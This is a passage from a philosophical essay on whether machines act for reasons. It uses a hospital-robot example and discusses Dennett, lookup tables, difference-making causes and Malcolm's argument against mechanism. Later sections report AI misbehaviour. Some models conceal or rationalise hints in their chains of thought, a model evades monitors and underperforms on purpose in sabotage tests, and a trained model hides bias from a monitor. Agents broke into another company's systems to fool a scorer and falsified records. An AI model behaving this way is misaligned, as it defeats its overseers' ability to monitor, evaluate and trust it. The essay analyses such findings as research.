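The remaining claim is that the same attributions can fit behaviour equally well even when its causes differ. A follower of Dennett can extend the earlier reply about the sack of laundry to say that two systems that behave alike in every possible situation don't differ in any way that matters to belief. To challenge this, the critic needs a machine that behaves exactly as a believer would in every situation, but whose internal workings make it hard to accept that it believes anything.

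### A table of answers and a body run from Mars

Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. It holds typed conversations of up to, say, an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length, and the machine stores the list. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. It answers each later remark in the same way, by finding a conversation that begins with everything typed so far. Anyone talking to it would think it intelligent. Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own and that all the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers.

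In Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example, a human body's sensory nerves send radio signals to a computer on Mars, which directs the body's muscles. The computer contains a vast but finite list of statements about what a typical human being would do, given a certain past and certain present sensations. The body therefore behaves as a person would. It also looks like a person, so a prejudice against metal and wires can't explain our reluctance to credit it with beliefs. That reluctance comes from the list more than from the distance to Mars, since we might still treat a robot and its planner as one system if the planner ran on a server in another building.

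Suppose the hospital robot works from a table like this. Everything its camera has recorded since it was switched on matches exactly one entry, "stop, call staff". An engineer wrote that entry years ago, after imagining that history and asking herself what a good robot would do. She may have taken the man's need into account, but nothing in the robot weighed it against the medicine. Yet every prediction the nurse makes about the robot will come true. The constitutive reading takes belief to consist in such predictability, so on that reading this robot has beliefs just as much as one with a working planner does.

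Dennett's example of Sally, a robot that behaves like Mary but runs a different program, comes close to this. Stich notes that Dennett allowed Sally's delays and errors to differ from Mary's, so careful timing might tell them apart. A table can also include delays and errors, so even that evidence would be missing here.

### Whether impossibility is an answer

Dennett replied that nobody could build such systems, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose the robot's software sorts each second of camera images into one of only 100 descriptions. After 40 seconds there are 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible histories, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the table needs an entry for each. Leaving out absurd histories doesn't help much, because even with only ten plausible descriptions per second, the table reaches the same size after 80 seconds. A machine small enough to exist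 needs another method, such as working out its response to a new situation from a limited stock of parts.

This is a good argument about evidence. If only a system with a rich inner organisation can behave flexibly for long, then flexible behaviour is a good sign of one, as defenders of the indicator reading would expect. But the constitutive reading is a claim about what belief consists in, and a counterexample to such a claim need not be something anyone could build. Perhaps every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart doesn't consist in having kidneys. We can see this by describing an animal that has one without the other, even if no such animal could live.

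Dennett's better reply is that he was not trying to analyse the ordinary concept of belief. Stich reports that Dennett compared his project to Church's thesis, the proposal to identify the intuitive idea of a procedure that anyone could follow mechanically with an exact mathematical notion. Nobody can prove the thesis, because the intuitive idea is not exact, but mathematicians find the replacement very useful. Dennett hoped to replace the ordinary concept of belief in the same way, keeping only "the parts of folk psychology worth caring about". Someone designing a replacement concept for science can reasonably ignore cases that will never arise. But then premise 2 shows only that some robots act for reasons in the new sense, and we would need a further argument that this sense is the one that matters for praise and blame.

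Although complete tables are impossible, small ones are common. Many chess programs play their first few moves from an opening book, a stored list of positions and recommended replies. A commentator might say that the program advanced a pawn to control the centre, and the later moves it calculates might support crediting it with that aim, but the pawn move came from the book. The robot's obstacle rule would be just as easy to build. Davidson's challenge concerns the reason for a particular action, so a single stored rule is enough to raise it, and calculations about the size of the universe are irrelevant.

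### What Dennett concedes

*Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (Dennett, 1981) uses two theories to explain a system. *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (Hoffman, 2003) describes everyday talk about beliefs and desires as first giving way to "intentional system theory", which then leads to "sub-personal cognitive psychology". Intentional system theory specifies what the system achieves, for example that the robot keeps track of who needs help and acts accordingly. Sub-personal cognitive psychology explains how the machinery achieves this, which Dennett never claimed the intentional stance could do.

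The fit between reason and behaviour needs explaining, because no part of the machinery responds to meaning. The planner multiplies and adds numbers, and each step depends only on those numbers, not on whether they have anything to do with a patient. Dennett similarly described the brain as a "syntactic engine" that mimics a "semantic engine". He meant that the brain responds only to the physical form of its signals, but its design makes it behave as if it responded to what they mean.

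Dennett also did not expect the lower-level theory to describe a separate part for each belief. Stich explains that Dennett classed beliefs as *abstracta*, or logical constructs, rather than *illata*, the unobserved objects that a scientific theory posits. A bookcase's centre of gravity is an abstractum. We can calculate it and use it to predict when the bookcase will fall over, but we won't find it by taking the bookcase apart. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* concludes that a pattern in someone's behaviour doesn't imply a similar pattern of activity in their brain.

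According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this division goes back to *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where Dennett first distinguished everyday accounts of what people can do from scientific accounts of their brains and nervous systems. Hornsby's *Personal and sub-personal* (2000) defends this early distinction. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* recounts how some philosophers have tried to map it onto a contrast between a "space of reasons" and a "space of causes". I doubt that the distinction answers Davidson's challenge, even if it lets one dismiss the obstacle rule as answering a question about machinery and not about the agent, because whether Smith was being friendly or stealing a wallet is already a question about Smith, not his neurons.

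Dennett also recognised reasons that nobody represents, which he called free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick will get more food without rivals, but the chick doesn't know this, and natural selection has no mind in which to consider it. Chicks that pushed the eggs out survived more often, so the behaviour spread. Something similar could be true of the robot. Suppose engineers tried out many versions of the motor controller and kept the one that scored best, which happened to halt in front of large objects. Halting protects people who have fallen, and this may be part of why that version did well, even if nobody ever thought of it.

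Dennett can therefore say that there is a reason why the robot stops for fallen patients, even if its planner never registers them. This reason explains why the robot has the rule, but it doesn't follow that the robot stopped *for* that reason. If a free-floating rationale were enough for acting for reasons, a cuckoo chick would meet the same condition of moral responsibility, and the conclusion of the main argument would be trivial.

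Dennett thus concedes that successful prediction leaves open which inner process stopped the wheels, but he denies that the robot has the belief only if a separate inner state with that content stopped them. The robot with both a planner and an obstacle rule is a hard case for this position, because even if we grant that it had the belief, we still want to know whether it acted on it. Dennett could say that there is no further fact of the matter, as he does about rival patterns in noisy data, but the controller's log records such a fact. If he instead leaves the question to the lower-level theory, premise 2 is false as it stands, because predictive success alone doesn't establish that the robot stopped for the man's sake.

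### Powers's demand for effective inner states

Powers, in *Topoi*, rejects the idea that we should merely adopt an intentional stance to interpret what computers do. He holds that a computer can be a moral agent only if it has intentional states of its own and these states cause its behaviour. He imagines a computer that kills Jones. In one version, it contains representations of where Jones is and that Jones is to be killed, and these lead it to use lethal force in the normal running of its software. In the other, an electrical surge causes the killing by switching a series of gates that the software doesn't control. Powers would be tempted to attribute moral agency only in the first version.

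Powers distinguishes internal from external intentional states. A sentence on a screen is an external state, and its meaning comes from people. Internal states would belong to the computer itself. They would emerge from its hardware and software without being identical to any particular configuration of them, much as many philosophers think beliefs depend on brain states without being identical to them. He doesn't think the computer would have to be conscious to have internal states.

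Powers says that we can't insist on inspecting such states to find out whether a computer has them, because we don't do this with people either. Scanning the brain of a man who was behaving strangely would tell us about his brain states, not his reasons. That is true, but Powers's own example shows that facts about a mechanism can rule a reason out. An investigator who discovers the surge knows that the computer's representations did not cause the death, without needing to know what, if anything, they meant to the computer.

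Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that moral agents need intentional states but suggests that there is only one kind, and that any state with the right function is an intentional state. Gudmunsen compares machines to collective agents such as companies, whose functional states count as intentional when others can suitably interpret them that way, and concludes that many artificial agents already have intentional states. How far this goes beyond Dennett depends on what "function" covers. The lookup table doesn't qualify if "function" includes how a state interacts with the machine's other states, but it does if "function" covers only which outputs follow which inputs, and then Davidson's problem arises again.

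### Difference-making causes

Christian List and Peter Menzies offered a more precise account of what it takes for a mental state to cause an action in 2009, and List has since applied it to AI. A difference-making cause is a state whose presence brings about the effect across similar circumstances and whose absence removes it. For a mental state to be a difference-making cause of an action, two counterfactuals must be true:

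1. If the agent had not had the state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had had the state in other similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote "yes", and with that intention he would also have raised it in similar circumstances. The exact state of his brain at that moment explains the action less well, because if a few neurons had fired slightly differently, he would still have had the same intention and raised his arm.

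Now suppose that the robot's planner did stop it and that no obstacle rule was involved. Many circuit states can realise the representation "person needs help", since the numbers in the planner change with the light and the angle of the camera. Comparing three candidate causes of the stop gives these results:

| Candidate cause | Without it | With it, in similar circumstances | Difference-making cause? |
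|---|---|---|---|
| The exact circuit state | The robot would still stop, because a slightly different state would represent the same thing | The robot would stop | No |
| The representation "person needs help" | The robot would drive on | The robot would stop | Yes |
| The representation "something unusual ahead" | The robot would drive on | The robot would often drive on, for example past a balloon | No |

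The exact circuit state is too specific, and "something unusual ahead" is too general. List makes a related point with the idea of a control variable, something we can change to produce systematic changes in something else. We can usually influence people more effectively by giving them information or motives than by interfering directly with their brains. If the same is true of a machine, so that changes in what it represents lead to orderly changes in what it does, this is a reason to explain its actions by its representations rather than its algorithm.

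The test also gives the right answer when the obstacle rule cut the power first. Without the representation "person needs help", the wheels would still have stopped, so it was not the difference-making cause of the stop, and the visitors were wrong.

The lookup table is a harder case, because it can pass both parts of the test even though no entry in it stands for a person's needing help in general. We could group together all the histories in which somebody needs help and the entry reads "stop, call staff", and define a state of the machine as having reached *some* entry in that group. If the robot had not been in that state, it would have driven on, and if it had been in that state in similar circumstances, it would still have stopped. A bookcase's centre of gravity can be a difference-making cause of its fall in much the same way, so a follower of Dennett could accept the whole account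 and still treat beliefs as abstracta.

A realist needs to add that the state must be a real feature of how the machine works. Dung adopts Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account of belief, which would add this requirement. It says that a system's informational states must be able to combine with one another and with different motives, have parts that stand for things such as objects and properties, and change in response to new evidence. Entries in the table do none of this. If an engineer changes the entry for this evening's history to "drive on", the robot will behave differently only after that exact history. If she could remove "person needs help" from a working planner, the robot would also stop calling nurses to other patients and would no longer mention the man if someone asked about the delay.

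We can add this condition to premise 2, so that a system acts for reasons if states representing those reasons are difference-making causes of what it does. The revised premise meets Davidson's challenge much better, but successful prediction is then only evidence that a system satisfies it.

In "Against Proportionality" (2012), Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober reject a central part of this account, the claim that a cause must be no more specific than its effect requires. In a well-known example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the triangle's being scarlet fails the first counterfactual. But the triangle was red by being scarlet, and it is odd to say that its being scarlet had no part in causing the peck. By the same reasoning, the exact circuit state was a cause of the robot's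 stop. The realist can accept this as long as the representation was also a cause, but she can no longer argue that the representation was the cause instead of the circuit state.

Backup causes are a more serious difficulty, and a familiar one for counterfactual accounts of causation. Suppose that the planner stopped the wheels this time, but the obstacle rule would have cut the power half a second later. The robot would then have stopped even if the planner had not represented the man as needing help. The test therefore implies that the representation didn't cause the stop, when in fact it did. One remedy is to describe the effect more exactly, as stopping a metre and a half from the man. Another is to ask what would have happened with the obstacle rule switched off. Both remedies require knowing that the robot has such a rule and when it takes effect, which an engineer can look up but a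 visitor in the corridor cannot see.

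## What can be found out about the reasons behind a machine's behaviour

If the hospital's engineers want to know why the robot stopped, they can test what it does in other situations, read what its planner wrote before the stop, examine the numbers inside the planner, or reconstruct the evening from the records. Any of these might show that the man's need for help fits the stop as a reason. To show that it was the robot's motivating reason, the engineers need evidence that the robot stopped because of a state representing his need.

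Some older machines make it easy to find the goals behind their behaviour. "Belief-desire-intention" systems, for example, were built to store their goals as explicit entries that an engineer can look up. A language model has no such list, because its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training.

### Measuring intention from behaviour

One way to proceed is to ask how well a machine's behaviour serves a given outcome, compared with everything else it could have done. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, turns this idea into a formula. He treats the machine as following a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. For a given situation and outcome, he calculates the probability that the machine's own policy will bring the outcome about. He also calculates the highest and lowest probabilities that any comparable policy could achieve from there.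 The "intention quotient" is:

(own probability − lowest probability) ÷ (highest probability − lowest probability)

A quotient of 1 means that no comparable policy would have made the outcome more likely, and a quotient of 0 means that none would have made it less likely.

Suppose the outcome is that a nurse reaches the fallen man within five minutes. When the robot first detects him, the best policy would achieve this with probability 0.95. The worst would achieve it with probability 0.05, because a nurse might happen to walk past. If the robot's own policy gives 0.80, its quotient is (0.80 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.83.

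The gap between the limits, here 0.90, measures how much the machine could affect the outcome. Cano Córdoba calls this gap "agency", using the word more narrowly than philosophers do. On a busy ward, where a nurse would almost certainly find the man anyway, the limits might be 0.90 and 0.95. A robot whose policy gave 0.91 there would have a quotient of 0.2, but that would be poor evidence of indifference, because the robot could hardly have changed the outcome. Cano Córdoba therefore weights each quotient by the agency in that situation when combining situations. The plain average of the quotients for the two situations is about 0.52, and the weighted average is 0.80.

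He tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian near a crosswalk, on a wet road with a parked truck blocking the view. He had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. For a finding of intention, he required a quotient of at least 0.75 and an average agency of at least 0.5. Over the recorded sequence of events, the quotient was 0.73 and the agency only 0.18, so he could draw no conclusion. He then varied the slipperiness of the road, the view and the pedestrian's readiness to step out. With 20 variations added, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, which met both thresholds. He also compared three drivers this way. A cautious one scored 0.14. A reckless one that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, and he could not reach a conclusion about it even with 100 scenarios.

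These scores match how he built the drivers, which is reassuring, but this is a fairly easy test to pass. He describes the thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and says a fuller validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of intention. The method also needs a model of everything relevant in the surroundings, which is much harder to supply for a hospital than for one simulated street.

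Cano Córdoba claims only that a high quotient is *evidence* of intending an outcome. A machine that acted at random could get a high score by chance, and the calculation leaves out what the machine believes. In his example, a self-driving car misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. It speeds up in every slow zone, which counts as evidence that it intends to break the limit there, although inspecting its internal states might show that it was trying to keep to the limit. He defends the measure in such cases by arguing that, to other road users, the faulty car behaves exactly like one that speeds on purpose. This may be enough to decide whether the manufacturer should recall the car, but not to identify the car's reason for speeding up.

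Side effects raise another difficulty. Stopping for the man also makes the medicine late. If the robot's policy makes lateness 0.80 likely, between the same limits of 0.05 and 0.95, the quotient for "the medicine arrives late" is also 0.83, yet nobody thinks the robot stopped in order to delay the medicine. Varying the scenario can help distinguish the side effect from the goal. If a second robot is free to take the medicine and the first hands it over, the quotient for lateness will fall while the quotient for getting help stays high.

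The measure takes only a robot's policy into account, so it can't distinguish two robots that follow the same policy through different internal processes, however much the situation varies. It can show that a reason fits a machine's behaviour across many situations, which is more than a visitor in the corridor can show, but it can't identify an internal state that made the difference to that behaviour.

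### What the machine writes about its reasons

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Just before the robot stopped, its planner might have written that a person was on the floor and needed help. An engineer who found this in the log would be tempted to close the investigation.

Whether to trust a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer depends on whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that its steps correspond to the process that actually produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning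 on standard test questions with nothing misleading added.

In a more controlled test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

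Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. He used 498 questions, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the developers may have updated the model.

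The judging method made a large difference even within Young's data. His main judge was another language model, which assessed whether the chain of thought presented the answer as *depending* on the hint. His second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Only the remaining cases went to a panel of three models.

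| Kind of hint | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

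The row about the professor shows Davidson's problem again. The text mentioned the professor in nearly every case, but in almost half of these cases the main judge found that it did not present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. The true rate is uncertain because Young checked the two methods against each other, not against human judgements.

He also compared the models' chains of thought with the final answers users see. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. If the hospital robot behaved like these models, its log would be a better guide to its reasons than what it told the nurses afterwards.

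The problem persists in newer models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could answer correctly without help. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while others gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 concealed the most. It followed a simple hint without acknowledging it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. For two other models, the difference was 3 points.

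When the hints needed calculation, the rate at which most models followed them without saying so fell close to the no-hint level. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often but nearly always disclosed them. An earlier team had suggested that this pattern arises because a model that can't work something out in a single pass through its network has to write down the steps, which anyone can then read. Dhoot and colleagues found that this can't be the whole explanation, since the models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it silently. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a model ignored a difficult hint because it couldn't decode the hint or because it was less inclined to use it.

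The result suggests that the robot's text may not reveal its reasons. The robot probably recognises a man on the floor in a single pass, so his need for help, or some other feature of the scene, could affect the planner without appearing in the text. Weighing the man against the medicine might take more steps, and the text would then be better evidence of the robot's reasons.

Training also seems to affect how openly the text acknowledges a hint's influence. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the correct answer, wrote that the hint disagreed, and stated that it would follow the hint anyway. After a further stage, which trained it on comparisons between better and worse responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended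 to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present this as its own insight. The finding concerns one family of models, but it shows that a hint can still affect the answer when the text offers a rationalisation instead of acknowledging the hint's influence.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety restrictions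 less often than Sol overall. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness in its own product. The more control a model has over its chain of thought, the more the text resembles testimony, which we trust only if we have grounds to think the witness is honest.

A written reason by itself shows only that the reason fits the behaviour. The hint experiments also show that something in the *input* made a difference, but not which inner state carried its influence. Engineers can also change the written reasoning itself. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. An engineer could similarly replace "a person needs help" in the planner's text with "a sack of laundry is in the way" and let the planner continue. If the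 robot then drove on each time she made this change, the original sentence would be a difference-making cause of the stop, but if the robot still stopped, the sentence was probably only a commentary.

### States inside the model

Another approach is to examine the planner's internal activity instead of its text. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small program that learns to sort a model's internal states into categories. They feed the model many true and false statements, record its internal states as numbers, and train the probe to identify the true statements from those numbers. If the probe also works on new statements, it may seem to have found what the model believes.

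Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised this inference in "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2024), which examined two prominent early methods. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. A probe for belief should handle both, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France disbelieves that it is not. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had picked up on some other feature that correlated with truth in the training examples. Later probes may avoid this failure, but they could still be detecting one of the many other features that correlate with truth, such as being widely repeated.

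Even a probe that never failed would show only that information is present, not that it affected the machine's behaviour. In the robot whose obstacle rule cut the power first, the probe would still detect a state representing the man's need.

To find out whether a model's internal state affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that state. Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) describes such experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany a recognisable concept. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The question had not changed, so the change inside the model must have caused the different answer.

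Another of their experiments comes closer to acting for a reason. When the model was asked for a rhyming couplet, its features for a possible final word, "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had represented an outcome, and that representation influenced the words it selected to reach it. This resembles the structure that Butlin requires of an agent acting for reasons, although the experiment doesn't show that the model valued the outcome in any richer sense.

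The same research shows how much a model's explanation can differ from the process it describes. The model added 36 and 59 using two processes at once, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything, and it may have learned from human texts how people explain addition.

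Of the evidence considered so far, only interventions can directly show that an internal state makes a difference to behaviour. An engineer could suppress the planner's "person needs help" features and see whether the robot drives past a fallen patient. She could also activate them when the robot is beside a sack of laundry and see whether it stops and calls a nurse. As a control, she should change unrelated features by the same amount, because disrupting a network in almost any way can change what it does. She would also need to test the robot with mannequins and people who are only resting, since the features might track human shapes rather than need.

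The method has serious limits. The Anthropic researchers worked with a simplified copy of the model's computation and found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A large artificial change may also push a network into a state it would never reach on its own. The experiment then shows what the state can do, which may differ from what it did in the case being investigated.

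### Whether the model has a stable belief to find

The experiments on Dallas and the couplet concern concepts that are active for a moment, whereas a belief is supposed to last and to guide behaviour in different settings. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such beliefs are hard to attribute to current language models. Testing a program that detects deception requires examples in which a model clearly says something it believes to be false, and they found that researchers don't have enough of these examples.

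In one case, researchers gave Google's model Gemini an opening instruction stating that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen through most attempts to make it stop. The researchers concluded that the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so the claim was not a lie. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. In another case, a test cast Gemini as a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Its reply included descriptions of its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers told models in such scenarios that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always returned to their normal identity.

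An observer who sees only the false statement can't tell a changed belief from a performance. The robot presents the same problem if the hospital holds safety drills. Its planner may stop for a man on the floor because it represents him as needing help, or because it has detected signs of a test and represents stopping as the expected response. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written scenarios from the same test as the secret agent scenario, it very often named an AI safety researcher. They caution that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion.

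This argument is especially troubling for premise 2 because Smith and colleagues largely share Dennett's view that belief is a matter of predictability. They argue that we usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming that it has certain desires, such as for food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure of the desires too, so many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. Even a supporter of the constitutive reading may then have to say that there is no definite fact about what the model believes.

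The robot's reasons are somewhat easier to find out than a chatbot's, because a chatbot's only actions in conversation are further statements, which leaves little to check its statements against. If the robot said the man was fine but stopped and called a nurse, we would have some reason to trust the action over the words. Smith and colleagues also suggest that systems which act may provide clearer evidence, although they expect more rival explanations in realistic settings.

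Smith and colleagues also describe behaviour that looks strategic but may be a learned reflex. In an experiment by another team, developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This behaviour fits very well with the idea that the model wanted to hide its bias from the monitor, but it could also be a habit of describing some people harshly, strengthened by training, with no representation of the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think the habit is the more likely explanation in such a narrow task. They recommend changing the circumstances in ways that should affect the model's behaviour only if it is planning. One could similarly test whether a dog that whines to be let out changes its tactics when its owner is obviously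 sceptical.

### Investigating after the event

Investigators of an accident have to start from what has already happened, whereas researchers in most of these studies choose the situation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the automatic scorer worked rather than by stealing the answers.

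Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, which counts against the simpler motive. But they had inferred from a published description of the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and would disqualify improper methods, so they worked hard to find out how the scorer operated and how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have handed in the answers they had.

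The agents' mistake makes the attribution more convincing. If their behaviour had suited the actual scorer, we could have explained it as the result of training that fitted them to such tests. But it suited a scorer that didn't exist, so a false belief explains the action, as it does with Othello. The agents also wrote to one another about the supposed check while they were working, rather than in reply to an investigator who might have suggested the idea.

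This is strong evidence of a fitting reason and some evidence that a representation of the check affected what the agents did, since it is hard to see why they would have gone to such trouble otherwise. The evidence is still indirect, because messages and chains of thought have all the weaknesses of texts. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data left out a small part of the relevant activity. Their conclusion also concerns an attack by about 700 agents, so it may not hold for every agent involved.

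Investigators can rerun a machine's decision under changed conditions, which they cannot do with a person's. If the hospital has saved the planner's exact state and camera images from the evening, engineers can rerun those few seconds with the obstacle rule switched off, then again with the "person needs help" features suppressed as well. The first run would show whether the planner could have stopped the robot by itself, and the second whether it needed those features to do so. Only the controller's log, however, would show whether the planner or the rule stopped the wheels that evening.

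## Whether choice survives a complete mechanical explanation

Suppose the engineers find that the planner, not the obstacle rule, stopped the wheels, and that they can write out every arithmetical step from the camera image to the stop. The steps include no reference to a man who needed help or a medicine that was due. A reader might conclude that the robot's reasons had nothing to do with the stop, or that the robot never had a choice about stopping.

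Watson distinguishes two worries in *Free Will* (1982), an anthology he edited. The worry about choice comes from determinism, and the worry about reasons comes from mechanism, the thesis that we can explain everything that happens without mentioning purposes, beliefs or desires. Mechanism would threaten reasons even if some events happened by chance.

### Malcolm's argument

In "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968), which Watson reprints, Norman Malcolm imagines a future science of the nervous system that explains every human movement not produced by an outside force. Under its laws, which make no reference to intentions, an organism with a certain structure makes a certain movement whenever it is in a certain neural state.

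In Malcolm's example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it. The everyday explanation relies on the principle that someone who wants his hat back, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something interferes. Malcolm thinks this principle is true because of what the words mean. If the man had a ladder and neither fear of heights nor anything else held him back, but he still didn't climb, then he wasn't really trying to get his hat. By contrast, a law connecting a neural state with a movement has to be discovered, and it could have turned out otherwise.

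Neuroscience therefore can't prove the everyday principle false, but it could show that the principle applies to nobody. Malcolm argues that a complete theory would do this:

1. If the theory is true, the man's neural state was sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
3. So his intention did not cause his movements, and the same is true of everyone else's intentions.
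4. Intentions that never affect behaviour are not intentions at all.
5. So if the theory is true, nobody has any intentions.

He supports the argument with a story about a door. A man turns the knob and the door opens, but a hidden motor opens it at that moment and turning the knob has no effect. The man did not open the door. If a second motor turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. The man may insist that he at least moved his hand, but the neural theory explains that movement too, without referring to his intentions.

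If mechanism is true, nobody can assert that it is, because asserting something is an intentional act. I can't sensibly say that I am unconscious, but someone else can say it of me. Anyone who asserts mechanism, however, supplies a counterexample to it. Malcolm suggests a motto for the mechanist, "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent". He doesn't claim that this proves mechanism false, since the world might have contained only organisms without intentions.

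This paradox does not arise for the robot, because the engineers can describe it as a mechanism without implying anything about themselves. The complete explanation that Malcolm had to imagine for people is also available for the robot in principle. If his argument is sound, no robot we can explain in this way acts for reasons, and premise 2 is false however well the intentional stance predicts its behavior.

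The weak point is the second step. The robot's circuit state was sufficient for the stop, but that doesn't mean the robot would have stopped whatever it represented. If it had not represented the man as needing help, its circuits would have been in a different state, and it might have driven on. So a representation can be a difference-making cause even though the circuits alone produce the behavior. The hidden motor is a misleading comparison because it would have opened the door whatever the man did with the knob.

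Malcolm anticipated a reply of this kind from philosophers who think that an intention is identical with a neural condition. He answered that the supposed identity is meaningless, because there is no way to discover whether an intention is located in the brain. But the reply needs only the weaker claim that the man could not have lacked the intention without some difference in his brain. This is hardly controversial for a robot, since an engineer suppresses its "person needs help" features by changing numbers. In a postscript, Malcolm admits that he has not proved that the two kinds of explanation cannot both be complete, and hopes that somebody will convincingly defend their compatibility.

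### Dennett's reply

Dennett attempted such a defence in "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), which Watson also reprints. He begins with cases in which a mechanical explanation does defeat an explanation by reasons. In one, a movement looks like a well-aimed kick until a doctor traces it to an epileptic discharge. In another, a man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred and a layman suspects a bet, until a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain. Dennett argues that the mechanical explanation defeats the explanation by reasons because of special features of these cases, not because it is mechanical.

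He first asks how we would predict whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Normally we do the multiplication ourselves and predict that it will. If the owner says his wife designed the calculator and is no mathematician, we have to study her blueprints. If he says he has just dropped it, we have to look for damage. In both cases we stop assuming that the calculator gets its arithmetic right, but we don't start assuming that it gets it wrong. The blueprints may show that it is bound to print 108, which is still the correct answer. Likewise, explaining behaviour without mentioning rationality doesn't imply that the behaviour was irrational.

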